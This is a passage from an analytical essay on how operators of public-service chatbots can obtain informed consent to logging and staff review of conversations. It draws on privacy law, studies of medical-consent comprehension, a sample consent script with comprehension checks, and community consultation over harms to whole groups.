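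People also have too many of these decisions to make. At 14 minutes each, reading the policies of 100 organisations would take over 23 hours. On his Privacy + Security Blog, Solove writes that even after 25 years of studying privacy, he can't make thoughtful choices about it. To judge one organisation, he would have to question its privacy officer and engineers and read its impact assessments and contracts. He uses the term "consent dilemma" for the problem that people can't make these choices well but would have even less say if the government made them all.

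Solove (2024) argues in *Murky Consent* that neither the American practice of treating silence as agreement nor the European demand for an explicit yes produces meaningful consent, which he defines as informed, free from coercion and manipulation, and given by someone able to assess the risks. Short notices leave out too much, and people don't read long ones. He therefore proposes that the law stop trying to perfect privacy consent and treat most of it as "murky", somewhere between yes and no. Murky consent would give an organisation only a weak licence to use data, and regulators could find that licence invalid at any time. The organisation would also have four duties: to obtain consent appropriately, to respect people's reasonable expectations, to be loyal to them, and to avoid unreasonable risk.

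Under such a rule, Selam's tap might allow the operator to answer her and perhaps to check a sample of redacted chats. It would be unlikely to let the operator pass her conversation to fraud investigators, which she had no reason to expect.

Solove would require more rigorous consent where the risk is higher. In *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, Stacy-Ann Elvy (2024) objects that the line between high and low risk is unclear, and argues that an organisation relying on consent should obtain it properly whatever the risk. American courts already examine whether an online customer had clear notice of the terms and unmistakably agreed to them. In a 2016 case, a federal appeals court refused to presume that someone who clicks a box knows what is further down the page or behind a link. That ruling would help Selam more if the operator had put the sentence about staff behind a link than if it was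 in plain view and she missed it, because the courts ask what a reasonable user would have noticed.

A stronger reply is that Solove sets the standard for meaningful consent too high. He requires people to be able to assess the risks, and he is probably right that few can, but on Millum and Bromwich's account consent doesn't require this. Selam needs to know that a person may read her words, which the operator can tell her in one short sentence that she can understand without knowing any engineering. However many other organisations ask for her data, this operator can still make its own request clear. If the law assumed that consent was nearly always a fiction, operators would have less reason to try.

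This reply works only for acts that an operator can describe in advance, such as saving and reading. The operator can't explain to Selam what might happen to the log in two years, or what someone could learn by combining it with other records, because it doesn't know these things itself. For these risks, Solove's weak licence is the better model, and the operator has to limit itself by rules that apply whichever option she tapped.

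### Which terms matter to chatbot users

If people must understand the facts that would affect their decision, it helps to know which facts those are. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025), published in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, reports a survey of 300 adults in the United States who use ChatGPT. Of these, 82 per cent considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents rated them as more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than phone calls. Even so, 47 per cent had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35 per cent their finances.

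Each person also read 30 vignettes, short invented scenarios in which somebody had shared their ChatGPT conversations with an outside organisation. They rated how appropriate and how worrying each one was, which produced 9,000 judgments on each question. The researchers randomly varied seven details:

- who received the conversations, for example a hospital, an insurer or a government agency
- the country where the recipient was based
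- the purpose
- which conversations the recipient got
- whether anyone had asked for the user's consent, merely informed the user, or done neither
- whether the conversations were anonymous
- whether software had removed identifying details.

Only three factors had a clear effect. On a 100-point scale, respondents rated sharing about 4 points less appropriate if nobody had told the user about the data collection than if somebody had asked for consent. Leaving in identifying details lowered the rating by another 2 points, and failing to anonymise the conversations lowered it by 1.4. Ratings were almost the same for a government agency as for a hospital.

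These effects are small. The researchers' model predicts a rating of 41 for sharing with a hospital to improve the AI when consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details are all in place, and 34 when none of them are. These terms mattered more than the recipient or the purpose, but even with all three, the average respondent was not convinced that the sharing was appropriate.

The difference between asking people and just telling them was only 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Respondents seem to have minded being uninformed more than having no choice. This gives some support to relying on public task and telling people plainly what the operator does, although people who depend on the service might feel differently about having no choice.

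Tran and colleagues did not test whether people care if a human or a computer reads their conversations, so the case for telling Selam about the staff rests on the philosophical arguments. Their sample also had a higher proportion of men, Democrats and graduates than the American population, and they did not select people for claiming benefits. They suggest that people may object to sharing whoever the recipient is, but we can't conclude from this that Selam doesn't care whether her conversation goes to a hospital or to the office that pays her.

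### The facts a user has to grasp

The legal basis, the names of suppliers and the exact storage period belong in a notice that people can look up. They describe the arrangement without changing what the user is agreeing to. Before she types her first message, she needs to grasp five facts:

1. The operator is asking for her permission, and she can refuse without affecting her payments or her case. If she thinks the tap only opens the chatbot, she has not consented even on Millum and Bromwich's narrow view. An operator that relies on public task should tell her instead that it is not asking, and how she can object.
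2. The operator keeps her words after the chatbot has answered, and clearing the chat on the phone may not delete them. This is the act she is agreeing to, and the word "saved" does not describe it well enough.
3. A member of staff may read what she writes. Reading is a different act from saving, and it departs from what people can reasonably expect of a machine.
4. The reader can, or cannot, tell who she is. Removing identifying details was one of the few things that changed the survey respondents' ratings, and it greatly affects how much risk she takes.
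5. The office that decides her payments, the immigration authorities or the police may be able to obtain the conversation. This is a risk and not part of the act, so on the narrow view the operator only has to disclose it clearly. But it could decide whether Selam asks her question at all, and the duty to check that someone understands is strongest when she has most to lose.

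## Explaining the logging and checking that it was understood

An operator can state these five facts in under a minute, but it also has to find out whether Selam has understood them. Medical researchers have been testing how well people understand what they consent to since the 1980s, and their results give a rough idea of how much of an explanation people take in.

### How well people understand medical consent

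*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of people who had joined clinical trials or enrolled their children.

| What people had to understand | Share who did | Nearest point about a chatbot log |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | The user can change her mind |
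| The nature of the study (that it was research) | 74.7% | The operator uses conversations to check the service |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | She can refuse |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% | The review mainly helps later users |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | Who might obtain the conversation |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | Who reads it |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% | Refusing does not cost her any help |
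| The placebo, a dummy treatment | 53.3% | None |
| Randomisation, the use of chance to assign treatments | 52.1% | None |

The two items that participants understood least have no equivalent in chatbot logging, so an operator has less to explain than a trial researcher. But a third of participants did not understand confidentiality, the item most similar to logging, and only 54.9 per cent could name at least one risk. Tam and colleagues found that understanding had not improved over 30 years. Some of the studies tested people years after they had consented, so the figures partly measure memory.

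Understanding also varies widely between places, which averages do not show. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that tested people's knowledge instead of asking how well informed they felt. The share who understood randomisation ranged from 10 to 96 per cent. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85 per cent of urban participants understood that taking part was voluntary, but only 21 per cent of rural participants did. In an Argentine study, 51.4 per cent of patients rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3 per cent scored high when tested.

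Each percentage in the table is for a single item, and the share of people who understood several items at once is lower. Take the first four. If understanding one made a person no more likely to understand another, the share who understood all four would be

0.758 × 0.747 × 0.747 × 0.740 ≈ 0.31.

About three quarters of people understood each of the four items, but the share who understood all four may be much lower. It would be 31 per cent if understanding one item had no bearing on understanding the others. It could be as high as 74 per cent, if everyone who understood the least understood item also understood the other three. It could also be zero, because the shares who missed each item add up to just over 100 per cent, so everyone could have missed at least one.

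Studies that counted the people who made no mistakes got results towards the lower end of that range. *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients* (2006) describes 204 people aged 50 or over who were joining a trial of forms for planning future medical care. Staff read them a simply worded consent form, and 28 per cent answered all seven questions correctly the first time. In *Clinical Research in Low-Literacy Populations*, about 40 per cent of patients could explain all eight main points at the first attempt.

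If 75 per cent of users understood each of the five facts about a log, only 24 per cent would understand all five, again assuming independence. An operator that wants at least 90 per cent to understand all five should aim for no more than 2 per cent misunderstanding each fact. At most 10 per cent of users would then misunderstand any of the facts, however the errors overlap.

### Explaining without relying on reading

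A trial in the Gambia dealt with a problem similar to that of chatbot users who read little. About half the adults in the study areas could not read, and the local languages have no standard written form. In *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia*, Afolabi, McGrath and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 311 adults who were joining a malaria treatment trial to one of two explanations. One group received the usual explanation, in which a trained field worker explained the English information sheet in the person's own language. The other group watched a video on a laptop in a quiet room. Trial staff acted out what would happen, a narrator explained it in Mandinka, Fula or Wolof, and animations showed side effects such as headaches and dark urine.

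Interviewers then tested everyone with 26 recorded questions, nine of them open-ended. The median score was 64 per cent in the video group and 40 per cent in the other group. The exact gain is uncertain because the article also gives video-group medians of 68 for men and 67 for women, and a median of 64 for the whole group is inconsistent with these, since it must lie between them. But the video group scored higher at every visit over the following four weeks.

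The video helped people without schooling, who made up 77 per cent of the sample. Their median score was 70 with the video and 45 without it, compared with 66.5 and 40 for people who had been to school. Afolabi and colleagues write that people with schooling scored higher, but their table shows the opposite. After adjusting for other factors, they found no clear link between schooling and scores. Women scored six points below men after the usual explanation, but only one point below after the video.

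People forgot much of what they had learned. The researchers followed participants for four weeks and estimated that the typical score would fall below half its starting value after 67.0 days in the video group and 40.6 days in the other. GOV.UK Chat keeps conversations for 12 months, so many users may have forgotten the terms long before GDS deletes their conversations. An operator should therefore repeat the explanation.

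The video also changed how people saw their right to leave. In focus groups, most people who had received the usual explanation thought it morally wrong to leave the trial early, while most who had seen the video said they were free to leave. One participant still preferred talking face to face because it made asking questions easier. The video took 19.4 minutes to watch, and viewers still missed about a third of the questions.

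A chatbot has about a minute to explain the logging. Ownby, Acevedo and colleagues (2015), in *Health literacy predicts participant understanding of orally-presented informed consent information*, tested an explanation of about that length. They showed 334 English and Spanish speakers a 50-second video in which a researcher described an invented trial of a cholesterol drug. On average, viewers answered 3.7 of six questions correctly. Among English speakers, 96 per cent knew what "voluntary" means, as did 85 per cent of Spanish speakers. But only 63 and 49 per cent respectively knew what would happen to someone who refused, although the researcher had said that refusing would not affect their treatment.

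Selam could make the same mistake about her payments, so the operator has to explain the consequence of refusing and check that she understands it. Replacing text with speech won't solve the problem on its own. In the study by Ownby and colleagues, health literacy, the ability to find and use health information, predicted scores even though nobody had to read a form. After they accounted for health literacy and other abilities, language and race no longer made a clear difference to scores.

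Bukini, Mbekenga and colleagues (2020), in *A qualitative study on aspects of consent for genomic research*, spoke to 43 people in a Tanzanian study of sickle cell genetics. Most thought that understanding depended more on the method of explanation, the language and the time allowed than on whether someone could read. Patients described being rushed, with the next patient at the door, and some people were ashamed to ask questions. Participants preferred to hear the explanation in a group and then decide individually. The researchers did not score anyone's understanding, and the Argentine results show that people can greatly overrate their own. But the patients' accounts of haste and shame are good evidence of what stops people from asking questions. A recording that Selam can replay as often as she likes would avoid both problems, though it could not answer her questions.

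The highest comprehension scores come from a study of digital consent materials in Spain, Britain and Romania. Fons-Martinez, Murciano-Gamborino and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Informed Consent/Assent in Clinical Trials Among Pregnant Women, Minors, and Adults*, showed 1,757 people web pages, documents, videos and infographics about invented vaccine trials. Average scores were between 82 and 85 per cent, but the study had no comparison group, people could keep the materials open while they answered, and about 70 per cent of the adults had been to university.

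The scoring also makes the results look better than they are. Adults got half marks for "don't know", so someone who gave that answer every time would score 50, and someone who guessed would score about the same on average. If 50 is treated as zero, the adults' 84.8 becomes about 70. The study is better evidence for offering several formats, because children and pregnant women most often chose video, while adults most often chose text on paper. But the materials took 35 to 40 minutes to view, and few people would spend that long before asking a chatbot about their rent.

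### Asking for consent in a conversation

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa can ask in mid-conversation for permission to share personal data with another company's service. In an example from Amazon's documentation, a user orders a taxi, and Alexa asks to share the user's name, location and phone number with the taxi service. Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?*, found several faults in this design. If the user doesn't reply within eight seconds, Alexa prompts her again. She has already said where she wants to go, and refusing will probably end the booking. The request takes about 20 seconds to play but leaves out who runs the service, and she can't withdraw her consent by voice.

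Most of these faults are easy to avoid. A benefits chatbot can ask for consent before the user types anything, wait as long as she needs, and let her withdraw the same way she agreed. It is harder to know who is answering. In a later study, *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, Seymour, Coté and Such (2023) asked experts to rate possible rules for spoken consent. They pointed out that a phone usually has a lock, but a voice assistant may take consent from the wrong person. They also recommended asking people to make fewer consent decisions, which favours one clear question about the log over several small ones.

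A chatbot could also explain the terms and take questions. *Inform the uninformed* (2023) describes Rumi, a chatbot that went through a consent form section by section, answered questions and recorded each person's decision. In an online study about social media, people who used Rumi read the form more thoroughly than those who got an ordinary form, and felt more equal to the researchers. They also gave better answers in the survey that followed.

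This design creates new problems for a benefits service. Selam might ask whether the police will see what she writes about her husband. If the chatbot logs that question, it records her secret before she has agreed to logging. It might also answer her incorrectly about its own terms. An operator should keep no record of the consent conversation and should answer common questions about the log with fixed, checked text.

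*Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) is the study closest to Selam's situation. It reports a survey of 315 married women with little schooling in rural India. Local volunteers carried out the survey in six ways, from paper interviews to phone calls with an AI voice. The ten questions began with age and ended with who decides whether the woman will have another child. On average, women answered 46 per cent of the questions in paper interviews and 74 per cent on the phone with a plain AI voice. The figure was 83 per cent when the AI voice used respectful greetings, spoke slowly and reminded women that they could skip questions, and 89 per cent when it also used local dialect and made small listening sounds such as "hmm".

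In Maurya's study, the chatbot versions that most often reminded people they could refuse had the highest completion, although operators may worry that such reminders make people leave. Maurya didn't assign the methods at random and changed several features at once, so the reminders may not explain the higher completion. Higher completion also doesn't show that people understood what happens to their answers.

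The women gave spoken consent, but nobody told them that the voice was an AI. Maurya explains that describing AI to people with little experience of it might have confused them without extra training. No ethics board had approved the study. Maurya acknowledges that the lack of disclosure limits informed consent and plans to test disclosure in a later study. The omission is serious because the most successful voice imitated a sympathetic listener. A woman who thought she was confiding in a person might have said less, or perhaps more, if she had known it was a machine, but she wasn't given that choice. Under the AI Act, an operator in Europe would have to tell her, and could do so in a short sentence such as "This is a computer program, not a person."

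### What carries over from clinics to chatbots

The medical percentages are a poor guide to how well chatbot users will understand logging and review, because the two settings differ in ways I don't expect to cancel out. Saving and reading a conversation are easier to explain than a placebo. But trial staff may spend half an hour with each person and can see when someone is confused. People joining a trial also expect to be asked for consent, while a chatbot user wants to get past the consent screen to an answer.

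The comparisons between methods are more useful. Speech and acted scenes helped people who had never been to school understand, many people misunderstood what refusing would mean, and people did not reliably judge how well they had understood. An operator can reasonably expect the same patterns among its users. However, none of these researchers tested what people understand about a chatbot log, so the operator has to measure that itself.

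A first test can be small. If 60 people in a row can explain a point correctly, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about one user in 20 would get it wrong, by the arithmetic used earlier for rare faults. The 60 people have to resemble the users, including those who read little, and each language needs its own test.

### Finding out what someone has understood

Many researchers check understanding by asking whether there are any questions. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88 per cent of research staff said they confirmed participants' understanding, mostly in this way. An earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions found no such check in nearly 83 per cent. Asking for questions is a weak check because people who have missed a point don't know to ask about it.

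Teach-back works better in principle. Staff ask people to put the main points in their own words, then re-explain anything they got wrong. *Teach-back*, a systematic review of its use in patient education, found benefits in 95 per cent of studies. Most of the studies measured learning immediately afterwards, so they provide little evidence of what people remember a month later.

True-or-false questions are quicker and easier for software to mark than open ones, but they make people look better informed. MacQueen, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of Closed-Ended, Open-Ended, and Perceived Informed Consent Comprehension Measures*, read a consent form for an invented HIV prevention trial to 80 women in Tanzania. Half the women, chosen at random, answered true-or-false questions, and the other half answered open questions on the same 39 points. The average scores were 32.4 with true-or-false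 questions and 23.8 with open ones. The women rated about 34 of the 39 points as easy to understand.

Guessing could explain most of the gap. Suppose a woman knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, getting half of her guesses right. A score of 32.4 then means that she got 25.8 points from answers she knew and 6.6 of the other 13.2 by guessing. The 25.8 points are only two above the average for open questions. Open questions can instead underestimate what a woman knows, since she may not mention something she knows or may be too shy to say much.

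With only three true-or-false questions, someone who guesses every answer passes one time in eight:

½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 users understand the explanation and the other 700 guess. All 300 pass the check, and so do about 88 of the guessers. Nearly a quarter of the users the operator counts as having understood were guessing.

Repeating a true-or-false question shows little about whether someone has understood, because anyone who knows their first answer was wrong also knows the right one. This casts some doubt on the later results of the study in which 28 per cent of people got all seven questions right at first. According to the university where the researchers worked (UCSF, 2006), staff reread the parts of the form that people had misunderstood and then repeated the true-or-false questions they had missed. After the second round 80 per cent had everything right, and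 eventually 98 per cent did. Hearing the form again probably taught people something, but some may simply have switched their answers.

### A script for a benefits chatbot

The script below is for an invented service that asks for consent, keeps conversations for 30 days and gives the same answers to people who refuse. The script has 126 words and takes about 58 seconds to read aloud at a slow 130 words a minute. The same words appear on the screen.

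> This is a computer program, not a person. May we keep what you write for 30 days? Someone who works here may read it, to check that the answers are right. They can't see your phone number, but they may guess who you are from what you write. If others use this phone, you may want to delete the chat afterwards, but we would still have our copy. The people who decide your payments can't open it, but the law can make us give it to the police or to fraud investigators. You can say no. Saying no will not affect your payments or the answers you get. Press 1 if we may keep it. Press 2 if we may not. You can also press 2 later if you change your mind.

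Every sentence in the script must be true of the service that uses it. If benefits staff can open the log, the operator must tell users this in the script. An operator that relies on public task as its lawful basis should replace the question with a statement, and the last line with a way to object.

After pressing 1, a person hears, "Please tell us in your own words, so we can check that we explained it well." They can answer by speaking, typing or choosing from pictures. With three pictures for each of three questions, someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 27 chance of passing.

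| Question | Answer that shows understanding | Explanation after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who might read what you write? | A person who works for the service | "A computer answers you now, but a worker may read it later." |
| What happens to your payments if you say no? | Nothing | "Your payments stay as they are. The people who decide them don't see your choice." |
| Who could make us hand over what you wrote? | The police or fraud investigators | "If the law orders us to give it to the police or fraud investigators, we have to." |

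The questions cover the reading of conversations, the consequence of refusing and the worst risk. A longer quiz would drive people away, so the operator can check before launch whether volunteers understand the remaining points.

### What happens after a wrong answer

Research studies may exclude people who fail a comprehension test. The protocol for *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans* makes patients ineligible if they still can't pass after three attempts. Exclusion from a trial can protect people from a risk they have not understood, but a benefits chatbot that excluded people this way would deny them answers about their payments. If it allowed only one attempt and its users did as well as the 204 older people in the 2006 study, it would turn away 72 per cent of them. People with lower literacy, who may need the help most, would fail more often.

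The test should therefore decide only whether the operator keeps the conversation:

1. If the user presses 2, the chatbot skips the test, keeps nothing and takes her question.
2. If she presses 1 and gets an answer wrong, she hears the explanation in the table, and the chatbot asks that question once more.
3. If she gets it wrong again, doesn't reply, or gives an answer the software can't judge, the chatbot tells her that it won't keep the conversation and takes her question.
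4. She can skip the test at any point, with the same result as pressing 2.

Bromwich argues that agreeing without understanding is worse than refusing without understanding. The operator should delete people's answers to the comprehension test immediately and keep only a count of how often each question is missed. If many people miss the same question, the script explaining the logging needs rewriting.

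In the 2006 study, a fifth of people still had something wrong after two rounds. If that happened here, the rule would exclude one in five of the people who had agreed to logging, and more of those who find the explanation hard. This would leave the same kind of gap in the evidence as refusals do. If the gap is too large to accept, the operator needs a different legal basis, because an easier test would only hide the lack of understanding.

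### Translation and shared phones

A correct translation can still mislead people. For *Linguistic and Cultural Challenges in Communication and Translation* (2015), Hanrahan, Sexton and colleagues interviewed 15 researchers and ethics committee members who worked on HIV studies in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. One said that "you can withdraw at any time" sounded, in the local language, as if the researchers were not serious about their work. Another cited a word that means an insect in one country and a penis in another country with the same language.

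Researchers often check a translation by having a second person translate it back into English. This can catch a missing sentence, but it may not reveal a tone that offends people or a word they never use. In the script, "You can say no" could sound careless or rude in some languages, and "keep" might suggest that the operator is taking something away. Teach-back with native speakers is a better check because it shows what they took the words to mean. The operator should record a tested version in each language rather than let the chatbot translate the script for each user.

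People may agree to a consent request even if they can't read the language it is written in. An expert interviewed for *Strategies for engaging “hard-to-reach” populations in a panel for digital health research* described people with limited Dutch who would sign a consent letter they could not read because they had been told to. Similarly, a helper who taps through the screens on a phone for a newcomer could give consent to something the newcomer has not understood.

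On a shared phone, the operator also has to ask the right person, or Selam's conversation could be saved because her sister-in-law consented. Recognising users by their voices would be unreliable and would require collecting more personal data. A simpler solution is to start every conversation unsaved and show the two choices each time, with a button that plays the full explanation. Regular users would have to tap once more per conversation, but that is a minor inconvenience compared with recording a stranger under someone else's name.

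The recorded explanation should never start by itself. A voice announcing a benefits service could reveal to people nearby that Selam is using it before she has typed anything. She needs to be able to read the script, follow it in pictures or listen through headphones, and answer the questions silently. The advice to delete the chat matters as much as the warning about the operator's copy. If she heard only that deleting the chat does not remove that copy, she might conclude that deleting is pointless and leave her question on the phone, where her sister-in-law could find it.

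## Consulting the community as well as the individual

Even if Selam understands every word of the consent script, her answer covers only her own conversation. What an operator learns from thousands of conversations can harm people who never used the chatbot, and no single user can prevent that by refusing.

### How a summary can harm a group

Suppose the aid agency's chatbot also serves a refugee settlement outside Selam's city. In one month, 400 of its 2,000 conversations there (20 per cent), each with a different person, include a question about how to avoid registration. Elsewhere the share is 5 per cent. The agency removes every name and phone number and reports the two percentages to its donors and the government. An official who reads the report might send the police into the settlement or make registration a condition of getting food. The people harmed would include residents who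 registered long ago and those who have no phone.

If one of the 400 had refused logging, the share would have been 399 out of 1,999, which still rounds to 20 per cent. The usual protections for individuals don't help much either. A group of 400 looks very safe by the standard of *k*-anonymity, and statisticians often hide small counts because a figure of two may point to two particular people, but here the harm comes from the large count.

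The figure may also mislead. Some residents may have wanted to avoid registering twice. Others may fear what happened to the Rohingya, whose registration data reached the government they had fled. Health research carries the same risk. The 2016 *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans*, from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), warn that results may suggest, "rightly or wrongly", that alcoholism or mental illness is unusually common in a group, and so expose its members to discrimination.

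But the guidelines also tell ethics committees to consider the harm of not doing the research or not publishing it. The same 400 conversations might reveal that the chatbot gives a wrong answer about registration, or that people are afraid of one registration office, and the agency might never find this out if it counted nothing.

### The Havasupai blood samples

The best-known dispute over harm of this kind involved the Havasupai, a small Native American tribe who live in the Grand Canyon. From 1990, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from members of the tribe, who had a high rate of diabetes and hoped the research would help. The consent form covered more than diabetes, allowing research into the causes of behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research implied that the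 tribe's ancestors had come from Asia, whereas the Havasupai believe they originated in the canyon.

In 2003, a member of the tribe learned about the other studies at a university presentation, and lawsuits followed. In 2010, the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members, return the remaining samples and give the tribe other help. Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether the form had covered the later studies.

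A chatbot operator that asks to keep conversations "to improve the service" uses similarly broad wording. Narrower wording would have solved only part of the problem for the Havasupai, because a finding about inbreeding or origins concerns all of them, including those who gave no blood. A donor who was happy for scientists to study her sample could not consent on her neighbours' behalf.

### Consultation, permission and veto

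If individuals can't agree to such risks for one another, perhaps the community should be asked. But it isn't always clear what it would be asked for. Health experts in Tanzania, Bangladesh and Germany, interviewed for *Consent Requirements for Testing Health Policies*, often used "consent" and "consultation" interchangeably. An operator could be asking for any of these:

- Consultation. The operator explains its plans and listens. It may change them, but it makes the decision.
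- Permission to approach individuals. Leaders or an assembly allow the operator to ask people one by one. They can keep the operator out, but each person can still say no.
- A collective veto. The community can stop the project, or a particular use of the data, even if some members want it.

In *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research*, Weijer and Emanuel (2000) identify a community's characteristics and then work out which protections those characteristics make possible. Some communities should have both consent and consultation, some consultation alone, and some need no extra protection. A tribe with an elected council can vote on a project, but the Swahili speakers of one city have no body that could vote on their behalf, so a chatbot operator can only consult them.

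CIOMS Guideline 7 requires researchers to engage the community early and throughout, including in the design of the consent process. Researchers should respect any custom that requires a leader's permission before they approach anyone. The community and the researchers negotiate disagreements, and they should specify in advance who has the final say. The community has no general veto and may not insist on changes that threaten the study's scientific validity, but if the two sides can't agree, the researchers may have to give up the study.

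Other sources give communities more power. *Valid Consent for Genomic Epidemiology in Developing Countries* describes malaria trials in Mali in which researchers sought the community's consent first. It argues that each social unit consulted must have a veto. *A qualitative study using traditional community assemblies to investigate community perspectives* reports that residents of western Kenya widely accepted the idea of reviewing research at a *baraza*, a traditional public assembly.

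The South African San Institute's *San Code of Research Ethics* (2017) requires researchers working with the San, Indigenous peoples of southern Africa, to take every project through a process managed by the San Council, from the first idea to publication. Andries Steenkamp, a San leader who helped to write the code, asked researchers to come "through the door, not the window". In the code, the San say that genomics researchers avoided their leaders, and that others photographed breastfeeding mothers in their homes or failed to report back as promised. The San can refuse to work again with an institution whose researchers break the code.

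The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, apply a similar idea to data. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under the second principle, Indigenous peoples should have authority over data about them, even when somebody else holds it. Neither the San Code nor CARE was written for refugees or benefit claimants, so they don't apply directly to most chatbots but can serve as examples.

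*The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* (Largent, Joffe and colleagues, 2024) deals with research that goes ahead without individual consent. It recommends consulting people like the future participants by default, partly because researchers in such studies don't see the refusals and low enrolment that would otherwise warn them something was wrong.

| Source | What it asks for | Can the community stop the project? |
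|---|---|---|
| Weijer and Emanuel | Depends on the type of community | Only where its consent is needed |
| CIOMS guidelines | Early and continuing engagement, and a leader's permission where custom requires it | Depends on who has the final say |
| *Valid Consent for Genomic Epidemiology in Developing Countries* | Community involvement always, community consent in many cases | Yes, where its consent is needed; any unit consulted can refuse |
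| South African San Institute | Approval through the San Council's process | Yes |
| CARE principles | Indigenous authority over data | Yes in principle, but each people decides how |
| Largent and colleagues | Consultation by default if there is no individual consent | No |

None of these sources allows a community to consent in place of its members. The CIOMS guidelines state that a leader's permission may "in no case" replace individual consent, and in the Mali model the community's agreement is only a precondition. In the United States, researchers can enrol unconscious emergency patients without consent after consulting the public, but their permission to do so comes from the regulations, not from the people consulted. *Use of deferred consent for severely ill children* notes that consultation does not make an unethical study ethical.

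If an operator relies on consent, a show of hands in the settlement can't replace each user's own answer, and could even distort it. Largent and colleagues suggest that participants might be reassured to hear that people like them had endorsed a study. Saying so is reasonable in a notice, but on a consent screen "your community has agreed" would pressure anyone who wanted to refuse.

If the operator relies on public task instead, nobody gives individual consent, and consultation is one of the few ways to find out what people would have refused. Largent and colleagues think consultation matters less for studies that only review records, because these don't change anyone's care. Checking a chatbot's answers is mostly a review of records, but reporting on a settlement is different because officials may act on what they read.

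### Whether the community should have a veto

Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, argues that researchers rarely need a community's separate permission. If everyone a project might affect could refuse, hardly any research would be possible, since even a small trial can make it harder for the neighbours to park. Some refusals would also conflict. Driving to work slightly endangers pedestrians, while staying at home very slightly endangers the neighbour downstairs, because the floor could collapse. The pedestrians and the neighbour can't both have a veto. Communities have a right to set rules about such risks, but in a democracy they already do so through the law.

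It is also hard to say which community should decide. Steel's example is a French trial of an antibiotic taken to prevent sexually transmitted infections. The trial enrolled gay men. Gay men in general had an interest in the result, but so did everyone else whom resistant bacteria might infect.

By this reasoning, a government chatbot that complies with data protection law already has the public's permission, but that is much less convincing for people asking about asylum. Selam arrived eight months ago and probably can't vote, and the refugees in the settlement did not elect the government that will read the report. Steel accepts that some states cannot speak for some groups, but he would keep the exceptions narrow.

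Steel compares such a group to an unconscious patient with no relatives present. Doctors should wait for the patient to wake up if the decision depends heavily on personal values and the delay is safe. They should go ahead if waiting would do harm and almost anyone would want the treatment. Steel puts research on cooling roof coatings for houses in the second category, since hardly anyone wants to suffer from the heat. Correcting a chatbot's answer about clinic hours also belongs there, but telling a government how many people in a settlement want to avoid registration does not, because residents might well object and the report isn't urgent.

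A veto over everything would have a price. Suppose an agency needs the agreement of five groups, and each has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all five agree is

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59.

With ten groups it falls to 35 per cent. If a refusal stopped all review, the chatbot would keep giving the settlement the same wrong answers. A veto can also protect the powerful. Male elders might block any count of questions about domestic violence to protect the settlement's reputation, and the women would lose evidence that they need a refuge.

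A narrower veto avoids most of these problems. The agency could let residents stop it from releasing any figure that names their settlement, but not from checking and correcting the chatbot's answers. If the elders blocked the figure on violence, the agency could still use it to plan its own services and could publish a national total.

### Who can speak for the group

Community leaders are often the wrong people to rely on, even though they are the easiest to find. Selam is unlikely to tell a meeting chaired by her husband's uncle that women need a quick way to hide their chats. Under the CIOMS guidelines, researchers should seek out women's views where all the leaders are men. *Community engagement strategies for genomic studies in Africa* quotes a stricter standard from Marsh and colleagues, who want "fair, balanced and accurate representation" of a community's many constituencies.

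Marsh worked at a large research programme in Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast, which has tried to rely less on leaders. Residents chose a network of representatives who were supposed to be typical of their neighbours and not to hold authority over them. Dorcas Kamuya and colleagues, who studied the network in 2013, considered it a promising way to show respect and improve consent, but concluded the programme still needed other ways to reach leaders and the vulnerable people least likely to speak up.

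Silence in a meeting is also hard to interpret. In a 2015 study, Kamuya and colleagues described "silent refusals" at Kilifi, in which people agreed to take part in research and then avoided the fieldworkers instead of saying no. People who raise no objections at an agency's public meeting may likewise be too polite to refuse openly.

Separate meetings can help an agency hear worries that residents are reluctant to mention in front of the elders. Suppose 10 per cent of residents have a certain worry, and 12 residents picked at random come to a meeting. The chance that at least one of them has the worry is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72 per cent. If only a quarter of those who have it would mention it in front of the elders, the chance that the agency hears about it is only 1 − 0.975^12, or 26 per cent. Now suppose only women have the worry, so it affects 20 per cent of them, and three quarters of those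 affected would mention it among other women. In a meeting of 12 women, the chance that the agency hears about it rises to 1 − 0.85^12, or 86 per cent.

A displaced population may have no established representatives. People who fled from different towns may share only a language and a settlement, and a man who calls himself their leader may just be the one who speaks the best English. An agency can still consult such people as long as it does not treat them as speaking for everyone. *Use of deferred consent for severely ill children* suggests concentrating on those most likely to be recruited into a study, which for a chatbot would mean its users. That is too narrow for group harm, because a report about the settlement affects residents who have never used the chatbot.

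### When consultation becomes a formality

Consulting a fair mix of people does not guarantee that anyone will act on what they say. Evidence on what works is limited. Writing about HIV research, MacQueen, Bhan and colleagues say that community engagement is hard to evaluate because the guidance on it is unsettled.

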